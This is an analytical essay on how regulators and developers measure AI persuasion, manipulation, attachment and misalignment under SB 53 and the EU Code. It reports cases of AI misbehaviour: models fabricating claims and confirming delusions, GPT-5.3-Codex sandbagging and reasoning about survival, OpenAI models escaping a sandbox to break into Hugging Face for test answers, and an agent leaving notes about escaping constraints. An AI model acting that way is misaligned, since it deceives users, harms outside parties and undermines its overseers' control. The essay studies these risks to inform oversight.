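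Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked much better, but many of the claims were wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the models' checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pushed for more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts making them up, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). If he is right, an election assistant instructed to persuade would make up more claims than one instructed to inform, even if nobody told it to lie.

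A shift of nine points is hard to judge without a human comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. AI still beat the debaters by 4.6 points. AI also persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group gave, while professional fundraisers persuaded people to give about 7 pence more than the control group.

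The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Much of the danger therefore came from an affordance, the freedom to send long replies instantly, which a company could restrict without retraining the model.

Chen and colleagues got a less alarming result in two American experiments with 10,417 people, where a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video. They used older models and told them to listen, build rapport and show compassion, as door-to-door canvassers do. In the British experiments, a similar prompt had worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive, so the prompt probably explains part of the difference. A developer that tested only one prompt could seriously underestimate how persuasive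 its model can be.

Most of the effect also fades. A month after the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained. In the study with debaters, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. The immediate figure is therefore useful for estimating the effect on a vote a week away, but is far too high for a vote a year away.

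Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 people in Britain the chance to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The prompt that stressed facts was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing (r = 0.05).

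Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, a developer that measures only effects on opinions has little reason to assume that its least persuasive model is also the least able to get people to act.

### How often a model manipulates

In all of these experiments, the model was told to persuade, so they measured capability. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) came closer to measuring propensity. This Google DeepMind study tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example through guilt, fear or false urgency.

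Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements under one of three conditions:

1. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative techniques.
2. The model had the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.
3. Participants read one-sided information cards and talked to no model.

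Another AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the hidden goal. The second figure shows that a model may manipulate without being told to, but it doesn't measure how often Gemini manipulates ordinary users. Measuring that would require conversations in which nobody gives the model a hidden goal.

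More manipulation did not reliably mean more success. In the policy conversations, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion. Counting manipulative replies therefore can't replace studying their effects on people. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should measure both, because a failed attempt to bypass someone's judgement is still a wrong.

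The model did best on investments and worst on health, and Indian participants responded differently from British and American ones on nearly every measure. None of the persuasion experiments described so far included people in an EU country, which makes them harder for developers to use as evidence under the Code.

Using another model in place of human participants is cheaper. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini as the "voter", and nearly all the models tested changed its stated position more than half the time. This may be a useful first check, but a language model may change its stated position for reasons that wouldn't persuade a person. Simulated users can also distort measurements of the tested model's own behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations, Gemini's rate of manipulative replies was higher than it had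 been with real people.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) doesn't need a convincing audience, because it measures only whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful, such as joining a terrorist group. This is a good way to study subjects on which no ethics board would allow a real experiment. But it measures whether a model will follow a harmful instruction, which again differs from whether it will manipulate people unasked.

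### Attachment and wellbeing

Measuring what months of AI companionship do to someone requires more than a single conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a model every weekday for four weeks, and compared them with 1,506 others who talked to it once. The researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking.

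The warmer versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but this lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment grew in the meantime, and people who had talked to warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when the conversations ended. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their mental or social health, though the trial didn't show that it harmed them either.

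Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 publicly released models for the same tendency. On a scale where 0 is the unadjusted model and 1 is the warmest version, the typical 2025 model scored about 0.28. A developer could score its next model before release and use the trial's results to estimate how attached users would become. The estimate would be rough, because the trial used one fairly old model and lasted only a month. Attachment also peaked at moderate warmth, so a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean stronger attachment.

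Observational studies can cover longer periods, but they can't easily separate cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. The companionship might have caused this, or people who were already withdrawing from others might have turned to AI.

### What the companies' logs show

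Only a developer can see most of what people do with its model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models did the reading:

1. A small model removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work.
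2. A larger one rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for several dangers. One was "reality distortion potential", which is severe if the model confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.
3. Models then grouped similar cases and wrote summaries without identifying details.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for reality distortion. In some of them, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases.

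These conversations *could* distort someone's beliefs. The researchers found signs that this had happened in 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a lower bound because someone who acts on a false belief may never come back to say so. The ratings are also less precise than the percentages suggest. The larger model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe" under this measure.

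OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that, among people active in a given week, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put its weekly users at 800 million. At that size, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. By February 2026, the company had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

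Such rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five users in 10,000 are in crisis, and that a classifier catches four of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 14 people, ten of whom are not in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges the problem of false positives and warns that its estimates may change materially.

Even an exact count wouldn't show how ChatGPT had affected these people, since many were presumably unwell before they used it and some may have found it helpful. OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT's responses are better evidence about the model. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut responses that broke its guidelines by 65% to 80% in these areas, and it added emotional reliance to the tests it runs before every release. Data from use therefore led to changes in both a model and a testing programme. But OpenAI wrote the guidelines,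 holds the logs and did the counting, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

Conversation logs are more informative when combined with a trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined an automated analysis of over 3 million conversations with a 28-day trial of 981 people. In both, very heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence, and a small group of users accounted for much of the emotional conversation. An average over all users would have hidden this group. The trial randomly assigned versions of the model and types of task, not hours of use, so it can't show that heavy use causes dependence.

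Researchers can also study cause and effect through sudden events. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares chatbot conversations from just before and after the announcement of the 2024 US presidential result. Political talk increased both inside and outside the US, but its tone and partisanship changed mainly among American users. This is good evidence that an election affects what people say to chatbots, but the method can't show whether these conversations affect elections, which is what an election official would want to know.

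Developers also report on the influence operations, or covert campaigns to sway public opinion, that they find on their services. These reports show that such campaigns exist, but they can't include campaigns that the developer missed or that used another developer's model. That gap matters because in 2025 Hackenburg's team trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Developers also usually can't tell how many people read the resulting posts, because the social media platforms hold those figures.

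### Surveys, panels and forecasts

Surveys are best at measuring exposure. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues asked a representative sample of British adults how they had used AI. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these people had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, so counting only users of dedicated companion apps would have missed them.

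People are much worse at reporting how AI has affected them. In the study with debaters, participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (r = 0.05). A survey that asked voters whether a chatbot had misled them would miss most of those it had misled. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize OpenAI's 2024 assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on raters' impressions of how persuasive a message was.

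Experiments cannot measure a risk like concentration of power. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could cause it. Rich campaigns and governments could afford the best systems, or the companies that build those systems could decide which positions the systems argue for. The researchers add that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities compete with wealthy rivals, but they do not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

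A panel of experts could try to forecast these effects. They would need to forecast something observable, such as whether one company's assistant will answer most of a country's questions about an election by 2030, so that someone could later check their answers. But experts disagree widely even on much narrower questions. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video ad's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to real life. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%, so a developer that reported only the median would hide how much the experts disagreed.

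### From one conversation to a population

The simplest population estimate multiplies four numbers:

people reached × share who have a conversation × change per conversation × share of the change that carries over to real life

Chen and colleagues supplied real figures for the first three. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.88%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, if the ad reached 130 million American adults, about 1.15 million would have a conversation. In the experiments, about 5 in every 100 people who had a conversation still supported a policy a month later that they otherwise would not have supported. Applied to 1.15 million conversations, that is about 57,000 people, and the researchers count each of them as one vote.

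The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions. The first row is their estimate, and the next two apply the experts' discounts. The last three rows are for a hypothetical assistant that already discusses the issue with a tenth of the same 130 million adults.

| Assumptions | Conversations | Net change in supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, 5-point effect, all of it carries over | 1.15 million | 57,000 |
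| Same, but 14% carries over | 1.15 million | 8,000 |
| Same, but 1% carries over | 1.15 million | 600 |
| Popular assistant pushes one side, 5-point effect | 13 million | 650,000 |
| Same, but a slight bias with a 0.1-point effect | 13 million | 13,000 |
| 5-point effect, but it pushes 55% of users one way and 45% the other | 13 million | 65,000 |

The results differ by a factor of about 1,000, although five of the six rows assume the same persuasiveness. A slight bias in a popular assistant moves more people than a strong push through an advertisement if only 14% of the push carries over. In the last row, the model changes 650,000 minds, but most of the changes cancel out, leaving a net shift of 65,000. A campaign manager would care about the net shift, while someone worried about the quality of public debate would care about all 650,000 changes.

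All six estimates also treat support for a policy as a vote, which is a generous assumption. The formula should not include the 9.4 points from the British experiments, because they measure how far the average person moved along a scale, not how many people changed sides.

Assumptions can reverse a conclusion as well as change the size of an estimate. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video ads. To be cautious, they assumed that only 1% of the ads' effect would carry over, the lowest figure experts gave, but that all of the chatbot's would. With the experts' median of 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per voter. If only 14% of the chatbot's effect also carried over, which the experts weren't asked about, persuading a voter with it would cost about $340 to $530. Getting people to talk to a chatbot about politics was the expensive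 part in 2025, and it becomes less of an obstacle as more people do so anyway.

### Do societal risks belong in rules for models?

The EU Code's drafters moved most societal risks off the compulsory list, partly because they thought other laws would handle them better, and SB 53 leaves out nearly all of them. CDT and other critics wanted model developers to assess more of these risks. The studies above offer some support for both positions.

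People who would keep these risks out of model rules can cite the table, in which the same model might change 600 minds or 650,000. An estimate made before release would then mostly reflect guesses about reach and institutions, which the developer doesn't control or understand especially well. A company required to produce such a number could fill a report with convenient assumptions. The one-to-one experiments don't solve this. Akbulut and colleagues say theirs only partly address manipulation of groups or whole societies, while the Code defines harmful manipulation in terms of large populations and powerful decision-makers.

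Others worry that a long list of risks would take attention away from catastrophic ones. The competition for money is modest. Chen and colleagues paid about $2.39 for each conversation with a recruited participant, so 10,000 conversations would cost about $24,000, though a long trial of wellbeing would cost far more. The attention of senior staff and of a small regulator is scarcer than money. An official who spends a month on a report about flattery can't spend that month on one about biological weapons. No measurement can determine how to weigh a common, moderate harm against an unlikely but enormous one.

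The argument that other laws suffice is weaker. Election law and the Digital Services Act bind campaigns and platforms, which, unlike the model's developer, can't retrain the model or read the developer's logs. A single update by the developer changes the model's behaviour in every conversation and in many of the products other companies build on it.

The market cannot be relied on to correct the problem either. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or judgement. Kirk and colleagues found that first impressions overstated how much people would like a warm, attentive model after a month. A company that trains its models on quick user ratings could make both problems worse while its customers appear satisfied.

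It therefore seems reasonable to require developers to measure the behaviours behind these risks, such as inventing news, confirming delusions or favouring one candidate, and to test how a few thousand people respond. It makes less sense to require each developer to forecast its model's effect on an election or on the distribution of power. Public bodies and independent researchers are better placed to estimate those effects, because they can study several companies' models at once. They would need figures that only the companies hold, including how many people discuss an election with each model and how often it pushes them towards one side. Under the Code, signatories are to consider analysing their logs after release, but they don't have to publish those figures.

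## Incidents, complaints and enforcement under the new rules

The new rules had their first real tests in 2026. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. In July, OpenAI models that were being evaluated broke into another company's systems. In August, the AI Office began to use its enforcement powers. None of these events appears to have led to a fine so far.

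### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The model was the first the company treated as High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required at that level. SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frameworks, so the dispute over the framework's wording bore on whether OpenAI had broken state law.

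The misalignment safeguards in question are meant to contain a model that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides what it can do, so the dispute was about whether OpenAI had to address a propensity.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the rules in a table. The row for High cyber capability has three parts:

1. *Threshold.* The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
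2. *Risk.* Attacks could become more common. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could get past OpenAI's own controls might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.
3. *Safeguards.* OpenAI must secure the model, protect against misuse once outsiders have access, and have safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use.

OpenAI's framework mentions long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, in its description of the risk but not in its list of safeguards. The Midas Project read the list on its own and concluded that any High model in wide internal use needs the safeguards. OpenAI read the list together with the risk description and concluded that the safeguards are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex did not. In the system card, OpenAI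 called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions.

The Midas Project's reading is better, though OpenAI's isn't absurd. Where OpenAI wanted to limit a safeguard, it did so in the safeguards column, for instance by requiring protection against misuse only for external deployment. In a second table, OpenAI already proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked category. If the cyber row required the same combination, it would add almost nothing to that table. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version published well before the dispute began, also took cyber to be the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

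It was also hard to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgement. The system card contains mixed evidence. An outside security firm, Irregular, found that the model solved none of the challenges in its test of multi-stage operations. But OpenAI's own exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours.

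OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out. It also had no reliable test for long-range autonomy, but it treated the model as lacking that autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, the safeguards would have applied under either reading of the requirement.

Developers have an obvious incentive to conclude that their systems are less capable. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

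OpenAI did study GPT-5.3-Codex's propensities. Apollo Research found low but non-zero rates of covert deception. It also found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on knowledge questions, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival". When told to sabotage another model, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI also monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. It conceded that this after-the-fact monitoring would not be adequate protection for internal deployment.

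Whether the safeguards applied depended on the framework's wording and on a capability that OpenAI could not measure well, not on any of these results. SB 53 requires a developer to address a propensity only if it has promised to, and in this case OpenAI was the first to interpret its own promise.

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. California's Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding appears to have followed. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

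### How the promises changed

OpenAI has since changed which of its documents SB 53 makes enforceable. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The new document does not include the disputed requirement.

OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as its own policy. Like Anthropic, it therefore has a detailed voluntary policy and a more general document for regulators. Breaking the voluntary policy probably no longer breaches SB 53, unless the company also misleads the public about it.

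The new document's three tiers for loss of control mainly describe what a model can do. A model in the second tier, for example, can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. How often the model tries to do so doesn't affect its tier.

The document sets no measurable tier for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, and it estimates severity and probability for the other three specified risks but not yet for this one. This largely settles the earlier question of whether OpenAI had an unpublished manipulation tier. The missing tier and estimates seem to fall short of the Code, which requires both for all four risks.

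OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may protect against influence operations better than testing beforehand. This is partly right, since a covert campaign involves many accounts and posts that a pre-release test can't reproduce. But Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini showed that a developer can measure in advance how persuasive its model is and how often it manipulates the person it is talking to.

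A model may exceed even a numerical limit on a propensity that looks very lenient. According to Gallagher, xAI set a limit of 1 in 2 for dishonesty on the MASK benchmark, and a week later released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was just under the limit at 49%.

xAI's release came before SB 53 took effect and before the AI Office could enforce the EU duties. It is still the clearest public example of a propensity result that, on a plain reading of the developer's own rule, should have stopped a release and did not.

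### The intrusion into Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with its usual safeguards against misuse switched off. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own evaluation.

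OpenAI accidentally learned about a propensity while trying to measure a capability. It had told the models to hack, but not to attack an outside company. Reporting only the share of challenges the models solved would have left out the most important result.

Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*) reported that several experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development of models at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the level and said it was carrying out a review.

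Johnston also argued that these models, which had reportedly operated on their own for days, clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. They were newer models, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong in February. But their autonomy seems to meet the condition under which OpenAI had accepted that safeguards against misalignment were necessary.

By July, however, OpenAI's promise to halt development was only voluntary. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its highest cyber tier in almost the same words as "Critical", but contains no explicit promise to stop development at that tier. If OpenAI had broken the promise, the Attorney General would have had little basis for enforcement under SB 53.

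### Why California's law did not cover it

According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion to the state because SB 53's reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state also said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

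SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developer may still apply, because it requires no harm and exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking. The main obstacle is the word "deceptive", because breaking through a barrier isn't the same as deceiving the people who built it.

Some earlier warning signs may fit the clause better. A letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues cites press reports that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about escaping the company's constraints. The letter also cites earlier tests in which monitoring systems were found disconnected. If the reports are accurate, they describe a possible tendency to subvert oversight. Whether OpenAI had to tell the state depends on details that outsiders don't have, such as what each test was designed to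 elicit.

Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong but the work wasn't finished. By September, Pho reported, Wiener was saying that Governor Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, the broader bill he vetoed in 2024. That bill's outside audits might have led someone to examine the test environment, though nobody can know whether they would have found the flaw.

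The EU's rules are broader here, because the Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it may well have had to tell the AI Office about an event that it didn't have to report in California. Any such report would be confidential.

KQED reported that in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping from tests. By mid-August, Meta had also disclosed that a model had reached a real organisation during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

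### What the attorneys general and OpenAI asked for

The 15 attorneys general sent their letter to OpenAI on 3 August. California's Attorney General did not sign it, and none of the 15 states has a law like SB 53. The signatories instead wrote that OpenAI may have violated general consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely.

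The list of records is arguably a better request for evidence about propensities than anything in SB 53. It covers earlier intrusions by any OpenAI model, the notes about escaping constraints, the company's rules for running evaluations safely, and concerns anyone had raised about safeguards. The request doesn't depend on what OpenAI had promised to test. But the Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories asked OpenAI only to keep these records, not to hand them over.

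Their demand to stop the evaluations is more questionable. The EU Code requires signatories to evaluate cyber offence with state-of-the-art methods, and under SB 53 large developers are expected to assess whether their models have dangerous capabilities. A company that stopped testing would know less about its models but could keep using them. Better containment would address the danger without losing the information that testing provides.

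OpenAI changed several decisions in the summer of 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes failures that pre-release tests had missed and that the company saw during limited internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. According to eWeek, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. It also expanded its monitoring. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company halts the process. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring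 adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work.

OpenAI stopped or delayed work because of evidence about model behaviour, although no provision of SB 53 required it to pause. Much of that evidence came from internal use and an accident rather than from pre-release tests.

Later that week, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Developers would also have to do more to prevent models from circumventing internal security controls.

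The amendment would be a real change because developers would have to monitor what their models do, whatever they had committed to in their frameworks. The monitoring would be narrow, covering break-ins like the one OpenAI had just caused but not models that deceive users, discriminate or invent election news.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the main criticism, from Darren Kimura, who heads a company specialising in AI control systems. He warned that the extra cost could create a regulatory "moat" around established firms. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it warned Newsom that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between this and his warning.

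The burden on rivals would depend on which companies the amendment covered. SB 53's stricter duties apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million, and a monitoring rule with the same threshold would exempt most start-ups. Computing costs would be roughly proportional to the amount of training a company does, but building the monitoring system is more of a fixed cost and would burden small companies more. California does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

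In September, OpenAI voluntarily began to publish more about its models' behaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. SB 53 does not require similar reports. Because the scheme is voluntary, OpenAI can change or end it.

Twelve days later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover investigations of misalignment incidents, among other subjects. Most of SB 53's public reporting takes place at release, so this would move the assessment much earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

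### The AI Office's first months

The EU's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

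The limit is the higher of the two amounts, so the percentage sets it once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office expected providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose and pose systemic risk. It also expected them to have prepared documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

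It is unclear whether those questions covered propensities or societal risks. Article 55 doesn't mention propensities, so if a question simply followed its wording, a provider could answer by listing capability tests. A request for the Model Report would give officials at least a description of propensities. If officials asked why a company had left discrimination off its list of systemic risks, they would be testing the judgement that keeps most societal risks out of the assessment.

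On 2 December, Mätzler still presented the August requests as the sign that enforcement had become active. This suggests that no fine or market restriction had followed, although the AI Office may have taken steps it hasn't announced.

The AI Office's capacity is limited. Stan reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. If they dealt only with the seven signatories named earlier and Meta, and only with the four specified risks, there would be about one person for each risk at each company (36/32 ≈ 1.1) and nobody for discrimination or mental health. The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and the AI Office has a new lead scientific adviser to support testing.

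The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on these models. These could be especially useful for learning about propensities. A recruitment company that uses a model to rank applicants might notice a bias the developer never tested for and give the AI Office evidence that no Model Report contains. Employees could reveal that a test never took place or that managers ignored the result.

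On 28 October, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the Code's Commitment 8 on who manages systemic risk inside a company. The commitment requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the process works. The report includes a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities, but it does not cover what the people responsible should measure.

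A company can fill every required role without running any new tests, so a checklist of roles could easily produce what Edelman called symbolic structures. The duty to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power seems more useful, because the Holmstrom–Milgrom model supports giving propensity tests their own resources.

The European Commission report interprets the Code by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and by the EU-law principle that a provision should have practical effect. This method may matter more than the report's subject. It would support reading the "and/or" in the evaluation duty to require a propensity test wherever the risk depends on how the model tends to behave. A similar report on that duty would do much more than this one to settle what developers must measure.

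### What a regulator would have to see

A careful developer and one that complies only superficially could publish very similar documents. To tell them apart, a regulator would first need a dated record, written before the test, stating which result would change the developer's decision. For GPT-5.3-Codex, this record would have specified what evidence of long-range autonomy OpenAI would accept. For Grok Code Fast 1, it would have shown whether xAI exempted coding models before or after seeing the score.

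The regulator would also need full logs of some test runs, including what the model did outside its assigned task, because the Hugging Face intrusion would hardly show up in a table of hacking scores. If it happened in only a few runs, the five random samples that the Code requires for each evaluation would probably not include it either.

Internal documents would show whether anyone used the assessment results. Officials could compare what executives read before a release with what the company later sent to the AI Office, and check whether staff objected and how the company responded. The AI Office can demand these documents, while California's Attorney General would depend more on employees coming forward or on a court case.

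For societal risks, the most revealing documents may be about tests a company never ran. If a company decided that discrimination wasn't a systemic risk, officials could ask what data it had looked at, who made the decision, and whether customers had complained about bias. A company that had examined the question would have records to show them, even if its conclusion was wrong.

The most demanding check would compare a developer's predictions with what happened after release, which requires predictions more specific than "unlikely". Suppose, for illustration, that a developer predicts its assistant will invent election news in one of every 100,000 campaign conversations. After a million such conversations, it should find about ten cases. If the prediction were correct and the cases independent, the probability of finding 30 or more would be below one in a million. A developer that found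 30 would therefore have to explain why its assessment was wrong.
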